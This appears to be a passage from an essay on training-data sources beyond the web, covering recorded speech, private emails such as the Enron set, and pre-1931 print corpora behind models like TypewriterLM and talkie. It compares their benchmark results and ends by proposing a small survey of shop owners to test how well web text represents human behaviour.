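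Recorded talk avoids publication, and it could supply a lot of text. If 1,000 volunteers each spoke 15,000 words a day, a year of recordings would contain about 5.5 billion words. But the volunteers' families, colleagues and customers would also have to agree to be recorded. People also leave a lot unsaid when they can see what they are talking about. Someone mending a puncture with a friend might say only "hold that" and "not there".

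Existing transcripts are much smaller and come from unusual situations. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, assembled to train a model called TypewriterLM. Proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supplied 39 million tokens, or 0.07%, and a collection of dialogues supplied less than a million. Trial witnesses were talking about what people had done, but the conduct described in a criminal court is a poor sample for a model to imitate.

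People write private letters and emails for a real purpose, usually to one reader. These can include plans that the writers didn't expect strangers to see, which makes them valuable to a designer who wants to know the true rate of fraud but also makes publishing them a serious intrusion. The Pile includes emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. A regulator released them during an investigation, without the employees' consent. Emails collected for an investigation are also a poor sample of ordinary office life. Old letters kept by families and archives have a different bias, usually towards people who were famous or literate.

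Print from before the web is the only one of these alternatives that developers have used on a large scale. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They ask how much of what people believe about language models is about human language in general, and how much is about the web.

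The model trained on the older text did about as well on basic language and arithmetic as one trained on FineWeb, a modern web corpus, but worse on knowledge. Both models had the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Scanning errors may explain some of the rest. In separate tests, training on text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

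Luo and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to the karma rule because one of their baselines was GPT-2 XL, the largest model trained on WebText. On a test of common sense based on modern web text, GPT-2 XL scored 48.8% and TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, even though TypewriterLM has more than four times as many parameters. The researchers then removed questions on modern subjects and had the rest rewritten in an older style. On this version, GPT-2 XL scored 41.2% and TypewriterLM scored 40.0%. Most of the gap had come from the test's modern subjects and wording, so a low score on a modern benchmark isn't good evidence that old text teaches less about everyday life.

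Old print is still far from a neutral sample. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, so publishers and then librarians selected most of its text. Most people alive in 1850 never published anything. Both teams warn that their models can produce offensive text because the models learned the values of the period. A designer who used old print would avoid modern clickbait, but the model might confidently defend empire. Since Levine and colleagues included newspapers, their corpus may well contain some of the penny papers too.

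Keeping the web out is also harder than it looks. TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because some journals in the collection were dated by their first issue instead of by volume. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI system to judge their model's answers while training it to hold conversations, and an earlier version answered in listicles after this stage.

None of these sources could replace the web for a system meant to help with almost any task, but researchers could use a small one to test how well web text represents human behaviour. They might pay 300 bicycle-shop owners to describe what they plan to do next month, without publishing or ranking the answers, and then ask a web-trained model for 300 plans. If 6 of the owners' plans and 30 of the model's contained a fake discount, the difference would be far too large to be chance. Unlike a comparison of pages above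 and below 3 karma, this test could detect the effects of adaptation, because the owners wouldn't be writing for an audience. However, some owners would hide their fake discounts from the researchers, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a plan that occurs once in a million, such as sabotaging every bicycle in town.
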